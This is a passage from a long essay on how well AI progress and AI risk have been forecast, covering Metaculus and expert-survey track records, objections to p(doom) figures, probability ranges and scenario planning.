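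Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasts' average Brier score was 0.258, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, but three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy. A fourth question, on persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

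### Metaculus's record

Metaculus has the longest record on AI questions. Its early results looked good. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports an average Brier score of 0.146 (lower is better) from a tournament that began in December 2018, but many of the tournament's 100 questions hadn't resolved. Metaculus examined 152 resolved questions in *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* (2023). On the 64 yes-or-no questions, the community's forecast scored 0.207, and a version that gave more weight to people with good records scored 0.182.

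Critics had called the community's forecasts "near chance" because their score of 0.207 was close to the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by answering 50% to everything. Metaculus replied that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect a score worse than 0.207 on any event with a probability between about 30% and 70%. In a simulation that assumed the community was perfectly calibrated on these 64 questions, the community scored worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time. This defence shows that the score is compatible with good calibration, but also that the forecasts were only modestly successful at separating what would happen from what wouldn't. A reader also pointed out that Metaculus was assessing itself.

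The community did better on the 88 questions that asked for a quantity or a date. Metaculus scored these by averaging the Brier score over every possible cut-off, such as "above 70%" and "above 71%". The community scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that treated every value in the permitted range as equally likely.

Metaculus forecasters have expected too much on some AI questions and too little on others. Dillon (2021), in *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, looked at 41 developments that could have happened by a deadline. The community's probabilities implied that about 17 or 18 would happen, and 11 did. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found that forecasters in a later contest had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated supercomputers and the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out across all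 69 resolved questions, leaving no visible overall bias. Prieto doubted that some of the overestimated quantities had much to do with AI, since the supercomputers mostly run numerical simulations.

A question that asks for a date resolves only once the event happens, so events that are running late are missing from the resolved questions. In six of the seven date questions that had resolved by the time of Dillon's study, the event happened earlier than the community expected, but this isn't proof that AI was beating expectations. Dillon therefore counted every date question, resolved or not. The community had given five of the events at least a 75% chance of happening by then, and only two had. Many other questions were overdue for resolution. Their author promised to resolve up to 40 of them within weeks, but hadn't done so 18 months later.

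Forecasters were also too confident in their ranges. Of 16 numerical outcomes in Dillon's study, only two fell inside the range the community gave a 50% chance, when about eight should have. Half of the 16 showed faster progress than expected and half slower, so the forecasters didn't consistently overestimate or underestimate progress.

### How the AGI dates moved

Metaculus has long asked forecasters when a "weakly general" AI will exist, roughly a single system that can pass a university entrance exam, interpret ambiguous sentences, play a video game and pass for a person in conversation. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a forecast of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the date the community had forecast in early 2020. January 2026 passed without settling the question, but that alone doesn't make the forecast bad, because the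 date was only a median.

Sarma and colleagues say that Metaculus's dates for AGI went from about 50 years away to about five. A calibrated forecaster's probability for an event by a fixed date can change a great deal, but she shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the change. If she expects the coming year's news to raise her probability from 20% to 30%, she should say 30% now. A long series of revisions in the same direction suggests that forecasters gave each piece of news too little weight. It could also reflect a single large surprise that emerged gradually, and we can't tell which from one question.

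### Older predictions and two surveys of researchers

People were getting these dates wrong long before Metaculus existed. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012) studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some of them from the 1950s. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' dates were similar to non-experts'. The study is now mainly of historical interest because the predictions predate modern AI and were mostly single dates, or phrases that Armstrong and Sotala had to turn into dates, with no probabilities to score.

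Surveys of researchers provide a better test because respondents gave dates with probabilities attached. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey and notes that the experts expected many of the milestones within ten years, so the outcomes would show how reliable they were. About seven years after the survey, Alexander graded 32 of those milestones in *Through a Glass Darkly*. By his count, the 352 experts' predictions were too early for six milestones and too late for six, and only one outcome fell outside their 90% range. They had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and he judged that it did so that year.

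A second survey in 2022 used the same questions, and its forecasts were badly wrong. Nine milestones had happened by the time Alexander graded it, all earlier than the experts' median dates. The experts had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so early. Some had happened before the survey. For example, an AI had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019, but the experts expected this in 2027. Five more came with ChatGPT, three months after the survey, though the experts' median dates for them were between four and ten years away.

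Alexander's explanation is that many respondents don't forecast a date. They pick a distance that sounds right for a hard but possible task, such as six years, whatever the year. If the task is solved in 2023, people who said "six years" in 2016 look much more accurate than people who said it in 2022. The typical milestone's forecast date moved three years later over the six years between the surveys, half the shift that a fixed distance would produce. The excellent result of 2016 may therefore have owed a good deal to luck. The longer-range forecasts from 2016 also look less accurate. Experts then didn't expect AI to match the best students in the Putnam, an American university mathematics competition, until 2051, but AI reached gold-medal standard in 2025, though in a different contest, the Olympiad.

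### When twenty misses are one mistake

These results suggest that forecasters underestimate progress on AI benchmarks. The evidence is weaker if many of the results share a cause, such as a new training method that raises scores in mathematics, coding and reading in the same year.

Suppose a forecaster considers 20 AI developments that might happen by a certain date. She thinks there is a 75% chance that progress will stay ordinary, in which case each has a 10% chance of happening. There is also a 25% chance of a breakthrough in training, and then each has a 90% chance. Her probability for every one of them is

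0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 90% = 30%.

Suppose the breakthrough comes and 18 of the 20 events happen. Her Brier score is then 0.45, far worse than if she had answered 50% to every question. A critic who treats the events as independent will calculate that, if each has a 30% chance, 15 or more of the 20 should happen about once in 23,000 attempts, and will conclude that she can't forecast. But under her own account of the world, which may have been exactly right, a result like this had about a one in four chance. Had progress stayed ordinary, about two of the events would have happened, her score would have been about 0.13, and people might have considered her a good forecaster.

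Statisticians have a formula for how much evidence such questions provide. If every pair of n questions has a correlation of ρ, they tell us about as much about the average as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. In this example ρ is 0.57, so the 20 questions are worth about 1.7. A hundred questions of the same kind would still be worth less than 1.8. Asking more questions about the same two years hardly helps, and what a judge of forecasters needs is questions from different periods, or about things with different causes.

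How strongly the four surprises in the 2022 tournament favour the experts over the superforecasters depends on whether the surprises were independent. If they were, the experts' probabilities multiply to about one in 500 and the superforecasters' to about one in 32,000, which favours the experts by 65 to 1. If the four were really one event, faster progress in language models, the average probabilities of 24.6% for the experts and 9.7% for the superforecasters suggest that it favoured the experts by only about 2.5 to 1. The truth is presumably somewhere between. Steinhardt's contest is not wholly separate evidence, since it covered overlapping years and similar tests.

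Dillon was equally cautious about the opposite result. If the questions were independent, there would have been only a 2.5% chance of 11 or fewer of the 41 developments happening, but he expected AI progress to be correlated across questions and so called the evidence of over-optimism weak. Misses in the same direction in several separate years would be harder to attribute to one cause. The benchmark results come fairly close to that, since forecasts from 2021, 2022 and late 2025 were all too low, but the AI Digest forecasters missed narrowly in both directions in 2025. The underestimation seems limited to particular groups at particular times, so adding a fixed correction to every AI forecast would be a mistake.

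### From two years to twenty

Most of these forecasts covered three years or less, while many forecasts of general AI cover 10 or 20. There is little evidence on whether accuracy falls over longer periods, and it is mixed. Prieto found no clear loss of accuracy between questions that resolved within a year of closing and those that took about two. The researchers surveyed in 2016 did well over seven years, while those surveyed in 2022 did badly within one, so the length of a forecast can't be the only thing that affects its accuracy. Outside AI, Tetlock's political experts were badly overconfident about the long term in their own fields, which is a reason for caution about long-term AI forecasts.

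A more useful test is whether people who do well on short-term questions hold different views about the long run, and so far they don't. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-term accuracy and estimates of the risks humanity faces by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 were about as accurate in their forecasts for 2025 as people who expected it later.

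One reason is that people can agree about the next benchmark result and disagree about what it means. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, of *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that general AI is several decades away. They disagree largely about how well a high benchmark score predicts performance on real work. If both expect a score of 80% and the score is 80%, the result doesn't show who is right. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) makes this point about forecasting tournaments in general: for the gravest long-run risks, feedback is slow and good short-run proxies are hard to find.

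The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% probability and experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence.

LEAP counts AGI as having arrived when more than half of its own panellists agree that a commercial system outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happens, a median date of 2050. Readers can easily overlook that the date is conditional. Together, the two figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050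 (half of 80%), so the chance reaches 50% later, probably in the late 2050s.

Panel votes are easy to misreport as well. One LEAP question asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. A forecaster who answers "30% will say rapid" is predicting a share of the vote, not giving rapid progress a 30% chance, and might think it almost impossible that most of the panel will choose "rapid". The Forecasting Research Institute revised its wording of the result in its report and in *Introducing LEAP* after readers, including titotal, pointed out the confusion.

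An AI system that is good at one kind of forecasting question may not be good at another kind about the same event. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on scientific advances in eight fields, using 4,760 events from January 2024 to March 2026. GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time when asked which of four possible methods would bring about an advance, but 49% of the time when asked whether a stated advance would happen by a certain date. The other models scored close to 50% on the date questions too, where always answering "no" would have scored 57%. The models were also substantially overconfident.

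All six also predicted dates that were too late on average, GPT-5.4 by more than nine months. This is another case of Dillon's trap. Wu and colleagues could include only advances that had already happened, so even a good forecaster's dates would look too late on average, because the list leaves out the advances that took longer. The gap between 79% and 49% is harder to dismiss, although some of the yes-or-no questions were altered versions of real findings and so required very fine distinctions about what was true. Still, even if a model is good at predicting how general AI might be built, that doesn't prove it can predict whether or when this will happen.

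### What words would have hidden

The prediction "AI companies' revenue will grow very fast in 2025" would have been correct whether revenue reached $16 billion or $30.4 billion, so the 421 forecasters would never have learned that their largest error was about revenue. On the seven-step scale used by US intelligence agencies, the superforecasters' 2.3% for Olympiad gold becomes "almost no chance" and the experts' 8.6% becomes "very unlikely". Readers would have seen that both groups were wrong, but not that the experts had thought the result nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters had.

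Numerical forecasts also show small changes in opinion. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP panellists gave probabilities that AI's impact by 2040 would reach various levels on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity and 9 is a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The most common description among experts was "technology of the century" both times, so the description alone would not have shown the change in their views.

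No one knows whether people who forecast AI in words do better or worse than people who use numbers. Some verbal predictions, including Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, have been graded, but those grades can't be compared with Brier scores. LEAP's cautious forecasts can't be properly compared with the company leaders' bolder warnings either, because "could" and "soon" can't be scored. A fair comparison would ask one group of people about the same AI events, with half the group forecasting in words and half in numbers. Outsiders who don't know the results would decide beforehand what each phrase commits its author to. Nobody seems to have tried this. Meanwhile, the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* has repeated the yearly survey in numbers and added a question about how much AI speeds up research.

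## Objections to putting numbers on general AI

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on making Anthropic's AI systems follow human values, put the chance that AI will kill all humans "within the next decade" at more than 10%. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes the alarm that followed. People in the AI industry call such a figure a p(doom), short for "probability of doom", and most critics of numerical AI forecasts have these figures in mind. Their objections are weaker against forecasts of when general AI will arrive, and weaker still against forecasts of next year's test scores.

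### No past cases and no theory

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the fullest objection in 2024, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a government that stops people from releasing AI models must give them reasons they could reasonably accept, and that a guess is not such a reason. They don't object in principle to giving a probability to a one-off event. When they republished the essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they added that numerical forecasts are generally good and that Narayanan advises the expert panel LEAP.

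Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can justify a probability only from past cases, a theory, or personal judgment. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a reference class always takes some judgment. A Greek exit from the euro, for instance, could have counted as a failed negotiation or as a withdrawal from an international agreement. But for human extinction through AI, people have had to rely on animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

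Molly Hickman, who worked for Metaculus at the time, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) that other grave risks, including nuclear war, also lack a clear reference class, and governments still have to think about them. She points to Metaculus's forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which stood at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. Over the same weeks, President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", a phrase Sherman Kent wanted analysts to avoid. The percentages were more informative. But countries have invaded their neighbours many times, so the example doesn't show that the method works for something that has never happened.

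Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* gave a better answer a few months before Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. It argues that the estimate should start low because the world has survived every technology so far, then rise because AI seems more likely to destroy the world than a new way of cracking walnuts does. This reasoning is sound, but two sensible people could use it and arrive at 0.1% and 10%. The missing reference class is therefore a serious problem for anyone who needs to know the risk of extinction to within a factor of ten, but a minor one for forecasts of benchmark scores and company revenue, which have years of past results. Forecasters of general AI can follow the trends leading towards it, but they have no earlier arrival from which to judge how far those trends must go.

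A good theory can make up for a lack of cases. Nobody has watched a giant asteroid strike the Earth, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, which they can use to estimate how often large ones should happen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky for long enough to ruin the world's farming. The nearest equivalent for AI is to estimate how much computation the human brain performs and assume that general AI will need about as much. Narayanan and Kapoor consider those assumptions far shakier than the astronomers'. The assumptions about computation also don't cover whether people would lose control of general AI.

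Hickman answers that a solid estimate of a very unlikely disaster may be less useful to a government than a large body of speculative work on a bigger risk. Alexander adds that when several models are available, people have to judge informally how far to trust each one, so every forecast is partly informal. Both are good reasons not to ignore a danger for lack of a model, but neither is a substitute for a model, so this step of the argument also holds for extinction. Forecasters of general AI do have models, based on trends in computing power and task length, though correcting the one behind *AI 2027* changed its forecast by a year and a half.

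### Can anyone check a forecaster's judgment?

That leaves personal judgment, and people's estimates of the chance of extinction vary widely. In the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the median AI expert gave extinction through AI by 2100 a 3% chance, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz concludes from such figures that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless" (*If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030*, The Irish Times, 2026).

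Some of the spread in these forecasts comes from comparing different events. In one example, Véliz compares a 30.5% chance that AI kills most of humanity by 2200 with the superforecasters' 0.38% chance that it kills everyone by 2100. But the tournament's forecasters all answered the same question and spent months trying to persuade one another, and their highest and lowest forecasts still differed by a factor of 100 or more.

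Alexander argues that a probability can deserve trust without a visible method. His example is Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters. If they give a president's impeachment a 17% chance, he thinks that number deserves trust because events they put at 17% happen about 17% of the time, and an oil trader who relied on their numbers would make money. He is right about impeachments, but that trust rests on the team's record on similar questions, and no team has such a record on extinction.

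Alexander is wrong that somebody who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should answer 50%. By the same reasoning, that person should give 50% to destruction before 2050 and 50% to destruction between 2050 and 2100, which together make it certain by 2100. Somebody completely ignorant has no basis for choosing any particular number. Alexander doesn't really need the claim, because he then says that everybody knows something relevant.

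Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody could detect a forecaster's habit of exaggerating rare risks. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and a second knows it too but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% sure of seeing the first forecaster's advantage in logarithmic scores, and about a trillion with Brier scores.

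This is too pessimistic. Their figures are so large because they have the two people forecast different events, so luck in which events happen outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, about 100,000 are enough under either rule, or about 1,000 if every event has a true chance below 1%. Simply counting how many events happen can require even fewer questions. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and the 1% is right, there is a 95% chance that at least one will happen. If the true chance is one in a million, almost certainly none will. The main difficulty is the missing reference class, since nobody has 300 independent questions that resemble extinction by AI. The objection also has little bearing on Hubinger's 10%, which isn't a small probability.

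Hickman suggests judging people by their forecasts of nearer AI developments and distrusting those who keep being surprised by progress. This works for nearer developments, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that past skill at forecasting AI milestones is evidence of future skill. But it hasn't yet helped settle the long-run disputes, because forecasters on both sides do about equally well on short-term questions, as Epoch AI found for 2025.

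Narayanan and Kapoor also expect estimates to be inflated, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and then spend their days among others who think so. The two leave aside reasons for underestimates because they think the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. A reader of the essay objected that uncertainty applies in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. That is a forecast about the same unprecedented event, and Hickman asks how large the increase would be.

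She argues more broadly that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. In her example, one person puts the chance of extinction through AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Both would worry more if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The first thinks such an attack has a 1% chance of happening and would raise their estimate of extinction to one in a thousand if it did. The second thinks the attack is 80% likely and would raise their estimate only to 10.2%.

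The first person's numbers contradict each other. A 1% chance of an attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction, gives a one-in-100,000 chance of extinction by that route alone. That is ten times the one-in-a-million chance that is supposed to cover every route. Hickman seems not to have noticed the mistake, but it helps her case. If the person had said "negligible" before the attack and "still very unlikely" after it, nobody could have found anything wrong.

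### Every task or every occupation

A number can also be unreliable because it depends on how the question is asked. The best evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that ran surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 of researchers with recent papers at leading AI venues. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the fourth survey, which the group ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The group sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained.

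Some participants say when they expect "high-level machine intelligence", which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others say when they expect "full automation of labor", which AI Impacts defines as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply. These are the median dates for a 50% chance:

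| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they can do every occupation. The date forecast for all occupations therefore shouldn't be later than the date forecast for all tasks. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap partly by the need for employers to adopt the machines, but adoption shouldn't matter to respondents who read the definition literally, because it requires only that the machines "could be built". According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the latest survey don't know why the gap is so large, though they think differences in definition and wording may contribute.

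Separate groups answered the two questions, as with the Istanbul forecasters asked about Poland, so no individual contradicted themselves. Perhaps people asked about "every task" think of test problems that AI keeps solving, while those asked about "every occupation" picture a surgeon or a priest.

Estimates also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which a milestone has a given probability of being reached, and others for the probability that it will be reached by a given year. The two forms should produce the same results, since someone who names 2045 as the year for 50% should answer 50% when asked about 2045. Sarma and colleagues report that framing shifts the estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Analysts' choices also affect the result. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends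 combining the answers about tasks and occupations into one forecast. It predicts that this will change the headline result a good deal, but expresses only moderate confidence that combining them is an improvement.

In the latest survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. Some very high answers raised the mean to 18.3%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how the previous round framed the question. When a different study asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Portfolio notes that both results can be true, because a person can think a disaster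 10% likely and still worry more about something else.

These effects show that most respondents have no considered date in mind and produce one when asked. They don't show that researchers would do better in words. Someone who said "not for a long time" about occupations and "fairly soon" about tasks would be just as inconsistent, but nobody could measure the inconsistency. The change of five years between the last two surveys is smaller than the effect of rephrasing the question, so it is informative only because the group kept its wording the same. The answers were also 21 months old when the group published them, and its sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues the group samples from.

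### Do numbers give an illusion of rigour?

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complains that Hubinger's 10% "sounds scientific" and lends authority to a claim with no data behind it. The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes p(doom) as making up a number to avoid thinking about many complications at once.

The reporting of Hubinger's forecast gives the critics some support, because some reports kept his percentage but changed the deadline that gives it meaning. He gave a 10% chance "within the next decade", and Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, correctly reports this as ten years. But Shendruk quotes the original and then discusses a 10% chance "by 2030". The Irish Times also gives 2030, and attributes the forecast to a whistleblower, apparently confusing Hubinger with a colleague who had just resigned.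 If the danger were the same every year, 10% over ten years would mean only about 4% by the end of 2030.

People can also agree on a number and disagree about what it means. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say they would want a figure about a thousand times lower before using the word "optimist". They suspect that experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which officials then translate back into vague fears.

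In survey experiments published in 2017 as *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser gave national security professionals assessments in either numbers or words. Those who received numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering additional information. If numbers created an illusion of rigour, we would expect the opposite.

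Numbers had a worse effect on the people who produced them. When the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, giving numbers increased their overconfidence, especially among those whose estimates were least accurate. The illusion that critics describe may therefore be real, but they may have misjudged who suffers from it, since the danger seems greater for a forecaster like Hubinger than for a minister who reads his forecast.

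The experiments concerned decisions about national security, and nobody seems to have repeated them with forecasts of general AI. Officials who deal with risk for a living may also handle a percentage more carefully than newspaper readers do. The second finding is more worrying for AI, because nobody yet knows who the weakest forecasters of general AI are. The organisers of a tournament can identify its weakest forecasters and train or ignore them.

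### Numbers and the reasons behind them

In a March 2024 essay, "Probability Is Not A Substitute For Reasoning", Ben Landau-Taylor of the consultancy Bismarck Analysis argued that a percentage on its own gives a reader nothing to examine or argue with. He also argued that forecasts of AGI's arrival are very far from meeting the conditions under which pooled predictions are known to be useful.

Alexander replies that a probability is the conclusion of a piece of reasoning. Reporting that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio puts a global AI catastrophe at 20% is like reporting that climatologists believe in global warming. It tells people that a knowledgeable person has found some arguments convincing, and anyone who wants the arguments can read them. But the comparison makes AI forecasts seem more reliable than they are, because climatologists largely agree with one another and have tested models.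 A quarter of AI researchers say 1% or less and another quarter say 25% or more, so a reader can't defer to all of them.

Landau-Taylor's complaint is strongest when somebody has to combine several forecasts. Suppose a minister initially thinks a rival country has a 50% chance of building general AI first, and three advisers each tell her the chance is 70%. If each adviser has separate evidence, their odds of 7 to 3 multiply to 343 to 27, or about 93%. If all three are relying on the same leaked report, her estimate should be 70%. She can't tell from the numbers whether their evidence is separate, but she would find out if they gave their reasons.

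In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put AI Impacts' extinction question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The typical answer was about 10%, the same as the median in the latest survey of researchers. He thinks the models were probably reproducing their training data, which includes published polls of experts. Their agreement therefore adds almost no evidence beyond the polls. Human forecasters can also repeat published figures, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn that the medians from the 2022 tournament may anchor later forecasts.

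Forecasters can avoid the problem by publishing numbers and reasons together. Carlsmith did so with his six premises, which is why Soares could dispute the fifth one instead of just objecting to the 5% estimate. The 2022 tournament also published its participants' detailed explanations. Narayanan and Kapoor praise it for that, though they find the explanations speculative. They think governments should ignore surveys that publish only pooled numbers.

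That goes too far for subjects where forecasters have a record. A campaign manager would be foolish to disregard a good forecaster's accurate hunch about an election, even if the forecaster can't explain it. Forecasters have no such record on general AI, so readers have to rely mostly on the stated reasons. The number then shows how strongly the forecaster thinks those reasons support the conclusion.

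### Giving a range

Some forecasters give a range to show their doubt. Wright reports that Amodei has put his p(doom) between 10% and 25%. This range could mean that his opinion changes from week to week, that he would settle on one figure if he thought about it longer, or that he thinks the evidence doesn't justify any single figure. Philosophers and statisticians call this last kind of belief an imprecise probability.

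Someone who gives an event a single probability has one fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. Someone whose probability is a range of 10 to 25% would buy the ticket below $10, sell it above $25, and do neither at prices in between. The wider the gap between those prices, the less the person thinks the evidence settles whether to buy or sell.

Alexander considers this unnecessary. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin you know is biased if you don't know which way. He thinks the 50% describes the balance between the outcomes, and anyone who wants to know how much information it is based on can ask. He is right about a single bet on the next toss, because the two coins are equally good bets.

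A fair coin and a coin biased in an unknown direction both have a 50% chance of landing heads on the first toss, but their chances differ once the result of that toss is known. Suppose the biased coin lands on its favoured side 80% of the time. If it comes up heads once, its chance of heads on the next toss rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, while the fair coin's chance stays at 50%. Someone who can wait before betting should therefore treat the two coins differently. Governments can often wait before acting on AI, so they need to know how far an estimate is likely to move. A forecaster can tell them with either a range or a conditional estimate. For the biased coin, a conditional estimate would be "50% now, and 68% if the first toss is heads". For AI, it might be "30% now, and 50% if a model completes a month-long research project unaided this year".

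A range can also show whether a decision depends on the missing evidence. The ministry whose precaution is worth buying at any probability above 20% should buy it if the range is 25 to 40%, and shouldn't if the range is 5 to 15%. Amodei's range of 10 to 25% includes the threshold, so the decision depends on which end the ministry takes more seriously. It can't calculate that, and has to decide whether it cares more about caution or saving money. Many honest ranges for extinction would be much wider than his and would leave nearly every such decision open.

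The main drawback of giving a probability range is that nobody can score it properly. Scoring the midpoint treats "10 to 25%" and "0 to 35%" as the same forecast. Scoring whichever number in the range turns out best gives a perfect Brier score to anyone who always says "0 to 100%". If the worst number counts, any single figure inside the range scores at least as well as the range, so forecasters have a reason to hide their doubts. For a group of "10 to 25%" forecasts, one can roughly check whether between 10% and 25% of the events happened, but forecasts of "0 to 100%" would always pass the same kind of check.

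Asking for a single number also distorts a forecaster's view. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the usual scoring rules rest on the assumption that a forecaster has one true belief, and that someone with a spread of beliefs gets the best expected score by reporting the average. A forecaster who thinks 0.1%, 1% and 10% equally plausible should report 3.7%, although her middle estimate is 1%. Neither figure shows that her estimates span a factor of a hundred.

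Ranges for dates are easier to score because they come with a probability. If someone is 80% sure that general AI will arrive between 2030 and 2045, a standard scoring rule adds one point for each year of the range's width and ten for each year by which the outcome misses it. Lower scores are better. If general AI arrives in 2036, this forecast scores 15, and a narrower 80% range of 2032 to 2040 scores 8. If it arrives in 2048, the first scores 45 and the second 88. Forecasters therefore do best under this rule by being as precise as they can justify, but nobody can apply it in full until general AI has arrived and people agree that it has.

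## Scenarios without probabilities, and ways to combine the two

Some planners respond to the doubts about numerical probabilities by using scenario planning. They write several contrasting accounts of the future, give none of them a probability, and look for decisions that would turn out tolerably in all of them. American and French government agencies began doing this in the 1950s, and the oil company Shell made the method famous by responding well to the 1973 jump in oil prices. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports that by 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies, said they used it.

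### How the exercise works

Take an employment ministry that wants to prepare for the AI of the early 2030s. Its planners begin with the fixed elements, which are the same in every story, such as roughly how many people will reach retirement age by 2032. Next they list the critical uncertainties, which matter a great deal to the ministry and which nobody can predict well. In the standard method that Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, describe, planners keep the two uncertainties that rank highest and take an extreme outcome at each end. The ministry might choose how soon AI can do most office work and how quickly employers adopt it:

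| | Employers adopt slowly | Employers adopt quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **AI can do most office work by 2031** | Slow fuse: the machines exist, but few firms use them | Sudden wave: office workers lose jobs in large numbers |
| **AI can't do so by 2031** | Quiet decade: little changes | Small cuts: firms automate one task at a time |

The planners then write a story for each box, often working backwards from the ending to what must have led to it. They also choose early indicators, events that would show which story is under way, such as a fall in advertised jobs for junior accountants. Finally, they test each policy in all four stories and call it robust if it does acceptably well in every one. Simplifying the benefit forms would probably be robust, while a large college for retraining accountants might be worth building only in the sudden wave.

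### Why planners leave out the numbers

Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, trace the scenario method to the planning of nuclear war. Analysts at RAND first tried to calculate the best strategy. In their model, the best strategy used a fleet of ageing bombers solely to overwhelm Soviet air defences. The bombers carried no bombs, because the United States was short of fissile material. The model did not account for the pilots' lives. Nobody had fought a war between nuclear powers, so the analysts had no experience they could use to correct the model. Herman Kahn, a RAND mathematician and physicist, proposed using imagined wars as "ersatz experience" instead.

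General AI also lacks past cases, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor distrust estimates of its risks. Many planners still share Kahn's view. The Oxford approach to scenario planning relies on plausibility and avoids percentages. It also avoids the labels "best case" and "worst case", according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy*. Planners worry that probabilities, which rest on what people already know, will lead them to dismiss the extreme outcomes that the exercise should make them consider.

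Assigning a probability to a scenario is also technically difficult, because a detailed story will almost never come true exactly. A useful probability would cover all the futures that the story represents, such as everything in the "sudden wave" box, and the planners would first have to define which futures belong in that box.

Avoiding probabilities only works if people understand "plausible" differently from "probable". Derbyshire and colleagues tested this on 264 native English speakers with degrees, who studied diagrams of what drives British house prices and deaths from COVID-19. They then saw a current figure for each and gave a high and a low value for a later date. One group gave "surprising" values, another "plausible" ones and a third "probable" ones. The current median house price was £264,244. The average gap between the high and low values depended partly on how complicated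 the diagram was:

| Wording | Simple diagram | Complex diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Surprising | £174,000 | £213,000 |
| Plausible | £100,000 | £83,000 |
| Probable | £66,000 | £85,000 |
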